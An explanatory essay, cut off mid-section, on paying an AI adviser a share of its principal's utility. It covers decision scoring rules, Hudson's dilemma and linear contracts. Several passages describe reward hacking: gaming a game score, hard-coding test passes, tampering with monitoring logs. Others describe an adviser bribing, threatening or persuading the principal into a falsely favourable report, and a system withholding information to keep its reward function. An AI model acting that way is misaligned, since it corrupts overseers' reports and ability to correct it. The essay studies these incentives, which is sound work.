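# Rewarding an AI in Proportion to Its Principal's Utility: Defining the Utility in Advance or Reporting It Later

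## The choice between defining utility in advance and reporting it later

One proposal for getting honest advice from an AI system is to give it a fixed share of whatever benefit its advice brings to the person or body it advises, so that it gains most by recommending the course that will turn out best for them. Someone has to put a number on that benefit. To define it in advance, people must correctly specify how good every possible outcome would be, including outcomes nobody has thought of. If the person who took the advice instead reports afterwards how well things went, the system gains from a favorable report, however that report comes about.

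### Principals, agents and utility

Economists, lawyers and political scientists call this general difficulty the principal-agent problem. A *principal* gives some of her authority to an *agent*, who acts on her behalf but does not always do what is best for her. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the value alignment problem in AI as a principal-agent problem in which engineers define a system's objective poorly or incompletely, and the system ends up with aims that differ from theirs. Here the principal may be a single user, a company or a government, and the agent is the AI system that makes recommendations or takes actions.

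To make "best for her" precise, economists use *utility*, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the principal. A utility function assigns such a number to every possible outcome. The principal usually has to decide before she knows which outcome she will get, so she compares actions by their *expected utility*: she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability under that action and adds up the products. For an action a, outcomes ω and a utility function u, this is

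EU(a) = Σ P(ω | a) × u(ω).

Suppose an AI adviser must recommend one of two plans and receives 10% of the principal's utility as its reward. Plan A gives the principal a utility of 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while plan B gives her 50 for certain. Plan A is better for her because its expected utility is 60, even though it leaves her with nothing 40% of the time. Her utilities must already reflect any dislike she has of that risk.

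In the model of *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020), the principal has a utility function but does not know how likely the outcomes are, so she consults an expert who has beliefs about this. She can't easily check the advice by its result, because she sees only what came of the plan she followed and never learns what the other plan would have brought. If she follows plan A and gets 0, the expert may have been honest and the principal unlucky.

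### Reward as a training signal and as a payment

The adviser's 10% is its *reward*, a word with two meanings here. An argument that holds for one meaning can fail for the other.

To most machine learning researchers, a reward is a training signal. In reinforcement learning, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), designers specify a reward function that assigns a value to every combination of state and action, and an algorithm then produces behaviour that scores well on that function. During training, the algorithm uses these values to adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

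*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how developers use a version of this on language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. This procedure doesn't require the language model to know that a reward exists or to want it.

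A reward can also be a payment that the agent knows about beforehand and acts to obtain. Rewards work this way in Oesterheld and Conitzer's opening example, where a firm facing a major strategic decision hires an outside expert who is better informed than the firm. One straightforward way to get truthful advice from him is to give him a fixed share of the firm at the outset.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to an apparent difficulty in carrying this picture over to machines. A human agent arrives with wants of his own, and the principal has to give him a reason to put her interests first. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle the two share a goal and the system needs no incentive. Their qualification is that the goal comes from the reward function as the designer actually stated it, and this may differ from what the designer wants. Once training has begun on a faulty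 function, a conflict of interest can arise, and with it strategic behaviour. (That a system trained on a reward function ends up pursuing that function is a further assumption. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and more than one set of aims can produce the same behaviour.)

The two-plan example shows why the difference matters. If the adviser wants its 10%, the promise of a share affects its recommendation the first time anyone asks, and the adviser can think of ways to raise its payoff that nobody has ever rewarded before. If engineers instead use 10% of the principal's utility only as a training signal, the adviser tends to recommend the sort of thing that scored well in the past, and offering it a larger future share doesn't change its current recommendation. Such a system can still come to influence the people who score it, but this happens more slowly, through training that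 strengthens behavior that happened to raise their scores.

Training may also produce a system that behaves as if it wanted payment. Rubi Hudson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, has looked at how this could happen with AI systems that make predictions and receive scores for accuracy. Such a system could raise its score by using a prediction to make the world more predictable, and it is fair to wonder why it ever would if nobody trained it to. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four routes:

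- The model might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score.
- Selection outside the ordinary training algorithm, such as economic competition, might favour models that steer events.
- A model that learned only from historical data might later work in a setting where it knows its predictions have effects.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than the gradual adjustment they use now.

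For practical purposes, a model that searches for the highest expected score acts like a consultant who wants his fee. Economic theorems about incentives assume an agent of this kind. Whether a given AI system fits that assumption is an empirical question.

### Reward hacking

In either sense of the word, an agent can obtain a high reward without achieving what its designers wanted the reward to represent. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. In a standard example, recounted by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, OpenAI rewarded a system with the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by spinning in circles around the targets that gave points, without finishing the race. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes language models that write trivial or hard-coded programs, which pass the tests without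 solving the general problem.

Wang and colleagues put the idea into symbols. Let r\*(x, y) be what the developers actually want from an output y in a situation x, and let r̃(x, y) be the proxy reward that training really uses. The gap between them is

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts a system towards outputs that maximise the proxy reward r̃ while the true reward r\* gets worse. The two tend to rise together early in training. Under stronger optimisation, the system reaches outputs that were rare in the data behind the proxy, and for these a high score no longer indicates quality. For the adviser, r\* is the utility the principal actually gets from the plan, and r̃ is the number multiplied by 10% to calculate the adviser's reward.

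A gap can come from the measure itself or from how it is applied. In the boat race, the designers had picked a poor measure, and the system did well on it exactly as they wrote it. A system can also leave the measure alone and interfere with whoever or whatever applies it. Wang and colleagues put such cases in separate classes. In one, the system manipulates the judge that scores it, and in another, it rewrites tests or tampers with the logs and tools people use to monitor it. A boat-racing system that got an honest scorekeeper to accept a false total would also be reward hacking, and better rules for awarding points wouldn't stop it.

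### Hudson's dilemma

The main objection to rewarding an AI adviser with a share of utility arose from a disagreement about a related idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer had asked which reward rules, which they call decision scoring rules, lead an expert to recommend the best action and predict honestly. Their answer is essentially to give or sell the expert shares in the principal's project. Hudson was working on joint scoring rules, which score several AI predictors against one another and leave the choice of action to the principal.

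In 2023, after Hudson and Johannes Treutlein posted an early version of that work online, Caspar Oesterheld commented that anyone with two AI systems could use a more obvious approach. One system recommends an action and gets a reward in proportion to the utility that follows. The other predicts the action's outcome and gets a score for accuracy. Hudson replied that someone would have to specify the principal's utility function, and that anyone who could do so properly might as well skip the predictors and train an AI to maximise the function directly. Oesterheld disagreed, arguing that the principal only has to give the reward after she has seen the outcome.

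In a 2024 post on joint scoring rules, Hudson extended the objection to rewards given after the fact, turning it into a dilemma. If the principal can fully define her utility function in advance, she has already solved much of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want). If a later report determines what her utility was, the reward encourages reward hacking through bribery, threats and other methods.

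The objection to defining utility in advance is that the scheme requires utilities as input, and these are hard to obtain. Plans A and B come with the numbers 100, 50 and 0, but real plans come with no such numbers, and if the 100 is wrong, an adviser that follows it faithfully may recommend the wrong plan. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties did not mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. In their view, reward functions are incomplete in the same way, routinely and for the most part unavoidably.

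A partly correct definition of utility can still be harmful. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) models an agent whose reward function covers only some of the things that give the principal utility, and finds conditions under which optimising that function indefinitely drives her overall utility arbitrarily low.

Hudson says "much of" the alignment problem, and the qualification is fair, because even a principal with a perfect utility function would have to get an AI system to act on it. If the system already wants the reward, the 10% share is enough to make it do so. If the share is only a training signal, it is unclear what training on it would produce.

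Reporting the utility later creates a different problem, because the adviser may gain by influencing the report. Suppose the adviser recommends plan A, the plan goes badly, and the principal's true utility is 0. The adviser's reward is a share of the utility she *reports*, so it may still be able to increase that reward by offering her a favour in return for a generous figure, threatening her, or persuading her that the plan worked. In a forum discussion of corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it, Hudson makes the more general point that a system optimising for whatever people point at still has an incentive to manipulate what they point at. A rule that rewards the adviser according to whatever utility the principal reports creates the same incentive.

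Hudson's papers are more cautious than the post. In the December 2024 preprint, Hudson objects that a utility function is often difficult to specify, and that paying in proportion to utility can also fail when outcomes change the principal's utility function or her "ability to report honestly". The peer-reviewed version, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025), refers to her ability to report it, without the word "honestly". Neither passage mentions bribes or threats.

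The wording matters somewhat, because a principal under threat can still report, though falsely, while one killed by the plan cannot report at all. A plan that changes what the principal values creates a problem that neither half of the dilemma covers, since she may report honestly but by standards the plan gave her. The post's stronger claim, that a later report *encourages* bribery, is about incentives, so it applies fully to an adviser that wants its reward and has some way to reach the person reporting, and less to an adviser that lacks either.

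There are also arrangements between the two. Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to have a court fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI designers could similarly plan to revise a reward function over time or let a third party complete it. A principal could likewise define the utility of ordinary outcomes in advance and report the utility of strange ones later, or she could have an outsider make the report. Some of the utility is still reported after the agent has started work, so the agent has a reason to influence whoever reports it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same problem with planned revisions, since a robot that expects its designer to rewrite its reward function may withhold information from the designer to keep the function it has.

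## Paying an adviser a share of the principal's utility

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under their assumptions, every reward rule that reliably draws out the best recommendation gives or sells the adviser shares in the principal's project. The principal can also pay the adviser to report honestly how much utility it expects the recommended plan to bring, but nothing else about the plan.

### The model

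The principal chooses from a finite list of actions, and nobody but the adviser can see its beliefs about where each one would lead. Events then run in a fixed order:

1. The principal commits to a rule for the reward.
2. The adviser recommends an action and gives a probability for each outcome that the action might bring.
3. The principal takes the recommended action.
4. She observes the outcome ω.
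5. She pays the adviser s(P̂, ω), an amount that depends on its prediction P̂ and on the outcome.

The function s is the *decision scoring rule*. It can't depend on what would have happened under another action. An honest report recommends an action that maximizes the expected value of the principal's utility u under the adviser's beliefs, and it gives the probabilities the adviser actually believes. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a rule *proper* if an honest report earns at least as much in expectation as any other report, whatever the adviser believes.

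A flat fee is proper because the adviser never gains by lying, but the adviser also loses nothing by recommending a plan at random. A stronger property rules this out. A rule is *strictly* proper with respect to the recommendation if every inferior recommendation lowers the adviser's expected reward.

In the full model, the principal may have evidence of her own, such as a market test result that the adviser hasn't seen. The adviser then recommends an action for each possible result and also predicts the result. The principal can safely reward this prediction for accuracy, because no recommendation can change the result.

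### Why a share works

Let the reward be c × u(ω), where c is a fixed number above 0. If the adviser recommends action a, its expected reward is

Σ P(ω | a) × c × u(ω) = c × EU(a).

Multiplying every expected utility by the same positive number does not change their order, so the action that is best for the principal is also best for the adviser. For example, let c = 0.1. Plan A gives the principal 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 6 to the adviser. Plan B gives the principal 50 for certain, so it is worth 5, and the adviser recommends A. If the adviser thought plan A had only a 40% chance of success, A would be worth 4 and it would recommend B, which would be the right advice given that belief.

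The size of c doesn't affect which plan the adviser recommends. An adviser paid a thousandth of the principal's utility compares 0.06 with 0.05 and makes the same choice. The principal can also add a fixed fee without changing the recommendation, since the adviser gets the fee whichever plan it recommends.

However, the payment under this rule doesn't depend on the adviser's prediction. After recommending plan A, the adviser could claim that success is 99% certain, whatever its actual estimate, and be paid the same. A principal who needs the probability for another purpose, such as deciding how much insurance to buy, would also want to pay for an honest estimate.

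### Why paying for accuracy fails

Statisticians have long had rules that reward honest probabilities. One of the oldest comes from Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. In the form that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of p(ω) receives

2p(ω) − Σ p(ω′)²,

where the sum runs over all the outcomes he gave probabilities for. A forecaster who has no influence on the event maximises his expected score by stating what he believes.

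Suppose the principal pays her adviser by this score alone. If the adviser recommends plan A and honestly gives success a probability of 0.6, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The adviser receives 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 if the plan succeeds and 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 if it fails, an average of 0.52. Exaggerating the chance of success to 0.9 would cut the average to 0.34, so once the adviser has recommended A, it does best to be honest about A.

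But the adviser can recommend plan B, whose outcome it knows for certain, and earn 2 − 1 = 1. Its forecast is then perfectly accurate, but the principal is given the wrong plan. The adviser would also earn 1 by recommending a third plan that was certain to leave her with nothing. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's general version, the best action has m equally likely outcomes and earns an honest adviser 1/m, while a bad action with a certain outcome earns 1.

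*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) attributes this failure to the fact that advice affects what can be observed. When the principal always follows the recommendation and sees only the outcome of the action she took, the report influences the event that determines its score. By contrast, when a farmer chooses between two crops, next summer's rainfall will be the same whichever she plants, so she can pay for an accurate rainfall forecast without distorting the advice. She can even reward a recommendation she didn't follow, by working out what it would have been worth to her given the actual weather.

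Could the principal pay a share and add a bonus for accuracy? With a 10% share plus the Brier score, plan A brings the adviser 6.52 and plan B brings 6, so it still recommends A. Now lower A's chance of success to 51%. A remains slightly better for the principal, at 51 against 50, but it brings the adviser only about 5.6, and B still brings 6. A smaller bonus would mislead the adviser less often. However small she makes it, though, some pair of plans will be close enough in utility for the bonus to decide between them. (Othman and Sandholm had pointed out incentive problems of this kind in 2010, in markets that predict the results of rival decisions.)

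### What a proper rule can draw out

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise this into a theorem covering every possible rule. The proof begins with two plans that have the same expected utility, for instance plan B and an even chance of 100 or 0. Suppose that under a proper rule an honest adviser expects to earn more from B. If the gamble improves very slightly, say to a 50.01% chance of 100, it becomes the better plan, and a proper rule must make the adviser at least as willing to recommend it as B. But the expected reward for honesty changes continuously with the adviser's beliefs, so a small enough improvement can't close the gap. The adviser still recommends B, so the rule can't be proper. Plans with equal expected utility must therefore earn an honest adviser equal expected rewards under a proper rule.

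(The continuity needs an argument of its own. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a linear function of the adviser's probabilities. Honesty earns the largest of these amounts, and the maximum of a family of linear functions is convex, which makes it continuous except possibly at the edges.)

The second half of the proof deals with a false prediction that has the right average. The adviser's real belief about plan A, P, is 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. It considers reporting a different distribution, P̂, with probabilities of 0.5 for 100, 0.2 for 50 and 0.3 for 0. Both average 60. Now P̂ is an equal mixture of P and a third distribution, P′, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the same outcomes, which also averages 60. Write S(X, Y) for the expected reward from reporting X when Y is true. Then

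S(P̂, P̂) = ½ S(P̂, P) + ½ S(P̂, P′) ≤ ½ S(P, P) + ½ S(P′, P′).

The inequality holds because under a proper rule no report does better than the truthful one. The first half of the proof showed that S(P, P), S(P′, P′) and S(P̂, P̂) are equal, since the three distributions have the same average. The two ends of the line are therefore equal, which is only possible if S(P̂, P) = S(P, P), so the adviser loses nothing by reporting P̂.

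So the principal can make the adviser expect less reward if it misstates the 60, but she can't do the same if it says the chance of getting nothing is 30% when it believes 40%. The theorem doesn't cover some edge cases, such as plans whose expected utility equals that of the best or worst possible outcome. It also doesn't cover an adviser that uses a second score only to break ties in the first.

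In theory this limitation is harmless, because a principal with the right utility function needs only expected utilities to choose well. But a principal who suspects that her u is wrong has more reason to ask what exactly might happen, and she can't give the adviser a strict incentive to answer honestly.

Since only the average matters, the adviser can simply report its expected utility, m. The next result fixes how the reward depends on y, the utility the principal actually obtains:

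s(m, y) = f(m) × y + g(m), with f(m) never below 0.

For any given report, the reward is an *affine* (straight-line) function of y. The proof again compares plans with equal averages. The expected reward must not change when the principal replaces part of a plan's payoff with a gamble that has the same average. Only an affine function meets this condition for every such gamble.

If the adviser's payment is not linear in the principal's utility, it can lead the adviser to recommend too much risk or too little. Suppose the adviser gets 10 if the principal obtains at least 100, and nothing otherwise. A gamble with a 30% chance of 100 then earns the adviser 3 on average, while plan B earns it nothing, so it recommends the gamble even though the gamble is worth 30 to her and plan B is worth 50. If the adviser is instead paid the square root of her utility, plan A earns it 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average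 and plan B about 7.07, so it recommends plan B even though the riskier plan A is better for her. If f were negative, the adviser would look for her worst option.

### Shares at rising prices

One can read the formula as a sale of shares. The principal offers the adviser shares in her project, each paying one unit of reward per unit of utility. The adviser buys f(m) shares, and g(m) covers the price. The principal charges more for each additional share, and her price list is the same for every action. The adviser keeps buying as long as the next share costs less than it expects a share to pay, so where it stops reveals how much utility it expects her to get.

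To see this in numbers, rescale utility so that the old 100 becomes 1. Plan A now gives 1 with probability 0.6, and plan B gives 0.5 for certain. Without private evidence, the simplest rule in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper becomes, apart from a constant,

reward = m·y − m²/2.

The adviser buys m shares. The price starts at 0 and rises in step with the quantity, so the total bill is the area under the line from 0 to m, or m²/2. If the adviser's true expectation is μ, its expected reward is

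m·μ − m²/2 = μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2.

The last term is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when m = μ. The remaining term, μ²/2, is larger for better plans. An honest report earns 0.6²/2 = 0.18 for plan A and 0.5²/2 = 0.125 for plan B. Claiming either 0.8 or 0.4 for plan A would earn only 0.16.

These are averages, and the honest adviser that recommends plan A ends up with 0.42 if the plan succeeds and owes 0.18 if it fails. If the principal doesn't want to collect money from an unlucky adviser, she can add 0.5 to every payment, which covers the largest possible loss and doesn't change the comparisons.

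Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove a general result that covers rules of this kind. Here the relevant curve is μ²/2, which bends upwards. Each report m selects the tangent to the curve at m, and the adviser's expected reward is the height of that tangent at its true μ. An upward-bending curve never falls below its tangents, so the adviser gets the highest expected reward from the tangent at μ, which it selects by reporting truthfully. Other curves that rise and bend upwards give other proper rules. If the curve is a straight line, the adviser holds the same number of shares whatever it reports, as it does under the plain 10% rule, so it has no positive reason to report m accurately.

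### Several advisers

A principal with several advisers might want to let them trade, as people do in prediction markets. A trader who thinks a price is too high can sell short, which means selling claims he doesn't own and profiting if they turn out to be worth less than he sold them for. Suppose the current estimate for plan A is 0.8 and a second adviser thinks it should be 0.6. In an ordinary market, that adviser would sell a share at 0.8, expect to pay out 0.6, and help correct the price.

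Short selling becomes dangerous when the principal uses the market to choose a plan. The adviser that sold the share receives 0.8 − y, so it gains more the lower the principal's utility is. If it knows of a plan that looks attractive but will fail, it has a reason to argue for that plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the other advisers' information leaves open what a given adviser might believe, that adviser's reward must itself be a proper decision scoring rule. The adviser can therefore never hold a negative number of shares, so no adviser may profit from the project's failure.

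Without short sales, a principal choosing between plans can't fully copy prediction markets, which reward people for moving the estimate towards the truth. If two advisers end up with the same beliefs about the other advisers' evidence and the expected utility, they must earn the same in expectation, even if one's information overturns the choice of plan and the other's merely confirms it. A strictly proper rule even gives a positive expected reward to an adviser that turns out to know nothing useful. The only remedy in the paper is to base each adviser's pay on how much the principal would have been willing to pay beforehand to learn its information.

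They also describe an exception, in which one adviser knows for certain which action is best and the principal always takes that action. The other adviser's prediction then can't affect the choice, so the principal can pay the first adviser in proportion to her own utility and the second for accuracy. Oesterheld later suggested the same division of labour in his comment to Hudson.

### What the result assumes about the adviser

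Comparing 6 with 5 assumes the adviser values reward linearly, so that an even chance of 10 is worth as much to it as a certain 5. Most people would rather have the certain 5. An adviser that values an amount r at √r would compare 0.6 × √10, about 1.90, with √5, about 2.24, and recommend plan B.

If the principal knows how the adviser values money, she can correct for it. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) credits Fang and colleagues with the correction for ordinary scoring rules, which is to apply the inverse of the adviser's valuation to each payment. Here she would pay the square of the 10% share, which is 100 or nothing for plan A and 25 for plan B. The adviser values these amounts at 10, 0 and 5, so the expected value is again 6 for plan A and 5 for plan B. In reinforcement learning, the standard objective is expected reward, so training treats reward linearly,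 but a trained system that wanted reward might not value it linearly.

The adviser must also have no stake of its own in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Under Boutilier's *compensation rule*, the mayor pays him an ordinary accuracy score minus whatever he gains from her decision. The deduction cancels his gain, leaving only the accuracy score. Boutilier proves that when the principal knows the expert's interests, every proper rule has this form.

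The same deduction works with shares. If an adviser with a 10% share also privately gains 2 whenever the principal chooses plan B, it gets 7 in total from B and 6 from A, so it recommends B. If the principal deducts 2 from its reward whenever she chooses B, it gets only 5 from B and recommends A.

To do this, she has to know about the 2. Boutilier calculates that if she knows each of the expert's interests only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or at most δ if she always picks the same point in the range, such as the bottom. His incentive to misreport is strongest when she is almost indifferent between two decisions, and a wrong choice then reduces her utility only slightly. These bounds are useful when the expert is a forecaster with a cousin in the banquet trade, but for an AI system whose aims nobody can read off reliably, δ may be too large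 for them to help much.

The expert may also say nothing and hope that the principal makes the decision he prefers. To rule this out regardless of what he expects her to do without his advice, she may have to offer him as much as the largest difference that her decision could make to him. She can afford this when his stake is small compared with hers. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), which connects this literature to the oversight of AI agents, finds that if the principal chooses the decision rule that maximises her own welfare, that rule destroys properness.

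Finally, the adviser in the model doesn't have to work for its beliefs. Suppose it could do research and learn for certain whether plan A will succeed. It would then recommend A when A works and B when A doesn't, and the principal's expected utility would rise from 60 to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. She gains 20 from the research, but an adviser with a 10% share gains only 2, and won't do the research if the effort would lower its own utility by more than that. With a share of a thousandth, it would gain 0.02. Even a tiny share is enough to get an honest recommendation based on what the adviser already knows, but not enough to get it to do much work.

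### Linear contracts in economics

Economists arrived at proportional pay mostly by studying effort. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) explains that the best contract for a worker might, in principle, specify a separate payment for every outcome the employer can observe. Contracts that pay a fixed proportion are still very common.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, offered an explanation. Their agent works over many periods and dislikes risk to a degree that doesn't depend on his wealth. The best scheme pays him a linear function of running totals such as profits. This is partly, they argue, because an agent with many available strategies can exploit a complicated nonlinear scheme. For example, a salesman with a bonus for reaching an annual target can stop working once he reaches it, or take wild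 risks in December if he is behind. A fixed commission gives him the same reason to sell on every day of the year. Unlike the share rule alone, their model covers an agent who dislikes risk, but only if his dislike takes the form they assume.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suspected that linear pay is popular because it is robust, and that traditional models, in which the principal has probabilities for everything, could not show this effectively. Carroll (2015) followed up on this suggestion in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* with a model that doesn't use those probabilities. The principal knows some of the actions the agent could take but not what others exist, and judges a contract by the worst result it could lead to.

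Suppose she offers 10% and knows that the agent could carry out plan B at no cost to himself. He can count on 5. If he does something else instead, perhaps something she has never heard of, he must expect at least 5 from it, and since she keeps nine times what he receives, she can expect at least 45. More generally, with a share α, she is sure of at least

(1 − α)/α × V,

where V is what the agent can expect, after his own costs, from the best action she knows about.

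Carroll proves that no contract gives the principal a better guarantee than the best plain share of output, assuming that both parties value money linearly and that the agent's pay is never negative. The proof uses a graph of expected pay against expected output. Whatever the agent does corresponds to a point in the region that the contract's pay curve spans, and he will only accept points at or above the pay he can already count on. A straight line that touches the edge of the region at the acceptable point worst for the principal can serve as a new contract. It never pays less than the old one, so the agent's floor is at least as high as before. Along the line, a higher floor for him means a higher floor for the principal, so her guarantee is at least as good. Removing any fixed payment that remains saves her money without changing what the agent does, which leaves a plain share.

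When effort is costly, the size of the share matters. If the only action the principal knows about brings in 60 on average and costs the agent 2.4, a 4% share just covers his cost and guarantees her nothing. The best she can do is a 20% share, which guarantees her 38.4. A 10% share guarantees her 32.4, and a 30% share guarantees her 36.4.

How far to rely on the theorem is debatable, because planning only for the worst case is very cautious. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) reports that Carroll himself sees the main contribution as capturing how a principal can have a guarantee with very little information, and doesn't mean the model to be read literally. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that the principal can usually get a better guarantee than the best single share provides by choosing at random between several linear contracts,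 each of which still gives the agent a share.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives a variant closer to the adviser's problem. The principal knows each action's cost to the agent and its average return, but not how the returns are distributed around that average. Linear contracts again give the best worst-case guarantee.

Carroll's guarantee is weaker than properness in one respect. An agent with costs of his own may choose an action that is easier for him over the one that is best for the principal, so she is guaranteed only a minimum payoff. But that minimum holds even if the agent can take actions she never imagined, and with an AI agent those may be the actions that worry her most.

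All of these results assume that the shared quantity is known correctly. Oesterheld and Conitzer's principal sees the outcome and applies a utility function u that is correct by assumption, so their theorem doesn't cover a false report of u. Carroll's principal observes output directly, and each action in his model consists of a cost and a probability distribution over real output. Even the actions the principal doesn't know about therefore exclude falsifying the output figure. If the agent could falsify it, the principal's guarantee of 45 would apply only to the payoff recorded in the accounts, not to her real payoff.

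## What has to be fixed before the agent acts

A principal who wants to pay an adviser by the share rule can settle three things in advance: the payment rule, such as 10% of her utility; her utility function; and the person or procedure that will value the actual outcome. Separating these makes Hudson's dilemma easier to assess. The share rule can't work without a payment rule, but it can work without a utility function defined in advance, as long as that person or procedure can value the outcome once it occurs.

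### Valuing one outcome instead of all of them

Oesterheld made this point to Hudson in 2023. He considered it an advantage of decision scoring rules that they require less of the principal's utility function.

Reporting the utility later can save the principal a lot of work. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe the result of a plan, there are 2²⁰ possible results, a little over a million. A full definition has to give the right utility for each of them, if only through a formula. Under Oesterheld's arrangement, the principal has to value only the result she got, and she can take account of facts that nobody listed in advance.

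She has to fix slightly more than the percentage, because the adviser will average her numbers over possible outcomes, and those averages have to match her preferences among risky plans. Suppose she gives plan B's result a 70 because it seems fairly good, but she values it the same as an even chance of the best result (100) or the worst (0). Its utility is then 50. The adviser expects a reward of 7 from plan B and 6 from plan A, so it recommends B, although she would have preferred A. To prevent this, she can name two reference outcomes for 0 and 100 and agree to report 70 only for a result she values the same as a 70% chance of the better one and a 30% chance of the worse. This defines part of her utility function in advance, but only for two outcomes.

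The adviser must also believe that she will pay. A fixed chance that she refuses lowers the expected reward for every plan by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the recommendation. But if the adviser suspects that she will refuse only when the bill is large, it has a reason to recommend plans likely to bring modest successes.

### What the adviser then maximises

Write R for the utility that the principal eventually reports. The adviser gets c × R, so its expected reward for recommending action a is c × E[R | a]. This splits into two parts:

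E[R | a] = EU(a) + E[R − u(ω) | a].

The first term is what the principal wants the adviser to maximise, and the second is the average error in her report. If the average error is the same for every action, the adviser still recommends the best one. The principal can add 10 to every report, or make random errors that cancel out on average, without harming the advice.

Errors that depend on the plan do change the advice. Suppose much of the benefit of plan A is hard to see, so she would report 70 for a success worth 100. The adviser expects a report of 0.6 × 70 = 42 from plan A and 50 from plan B, and recommends B. It has forecast her reports correctly and hasn't deceived or pressured anyone, but she would undervalue plan A's success.

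To make this forecast, the adviser must predict what each plan will do, how much of it she will notice, and what she will think it is worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer's consultant has an easier job if the firm's utility is its profit, because he only has to forecast the profit, whereas an adviser to a person needs a model of that person's judgement. She no longer has to write down her utility function, but the adviser has to estimate how she will report her utility, and her reports may differ from the utility itself. If the adviser bases this estimate on her past reports, it will be least reliable for plans unlike any she has tried.

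Properness doesn't protect her from this, because it guarantees only that the adviser reports its beliefs honestly, and those now include beliefs about her. If she also uses rising share prices to ask how much utility the adviser expects, its honest answer will be the utility it expects her to report.

Oesterheld's reply therefore answers the objection that the scheme needs a utility function in advance. It leaves open the other half of the dilemma in Hudson's 2024 post, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, which is about the incentives that a later report creates. How much weight those incentives should carry depends on whether people could avoid the risk by writing a good enough definition in advance.

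### Why definitions stay incomplete

The ideal version of such a definition is what lawyers and economists call a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that states what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, such a contract would perfectly align the agent's incentives with the principal's objective, but specialists have recognised for decades that people routinely can't write one. Drafters fail to foresee some circumstances and can't afford to work through others. Courts can't verify certain facts at a reasonable cost, and some facts are hard to describe unambiguously.

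Designers of reward functions face the same problems as people who write contracts. They overlook side effects, and they leave out contingencies that would take too much engineering to handle. They also leave out values that no known technique can get a system to learn, much as contracts leave out facts that no court can verify. When designers leave gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them later, it matters how much harm the system could do in the meantime.

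Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a further difficulty for principals that are groups. Citing the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, they argue that no coherent measure of social welfare follows from individuals' assessments of their own utility alone. Someone has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue. A government or a company with many owners therefore may not have an existing utility function to write down.

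Their main example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After training, a vase of water appears in its path. The reward function covers boxes but not vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker with the same contract, paid by the box, would walk around it. Law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, as both parties knew they would, so if she broke the vase she might have to pay for it, lose her job, or feel ashamed.

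A general clause such as "change as little as possible" is a poor substitute for these implied terms. The boxes might hold equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution must let AI systems draw on such outside norms. A principal could include these norms in a definition, for instance by deducting whatever a fair-minded court would award for the vase. But the court would have to examine the vase afterwards, so part of the valuation would again come later.

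They also discuss selling the firm to the agent, an economic remedy close to the share rule that may be best when a contract can't cover the decisions that matter and the agent makes most of them. The equivalent for an AI system is to give it the principal's true utility function. Short of that, they suggest rewarding a system partly for the wider returns of the business it serves. A company that develops software to tag photographs might reward it for the size of the social network, advertising revenue, staff retention and the absence of bad press, as well as for correct tags. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, the offence probably hurt the company on all of these measures, though nobody had included it in the tagging objective. With rewards of this kind, designers don't have to list every possible offence, but the rewards work only if other people react and the company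 records the reaction.

### What an omission costs

An incomplete definition of the utility is not always harmful. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and the principal always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The principal gives a robot a proxy utility function that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

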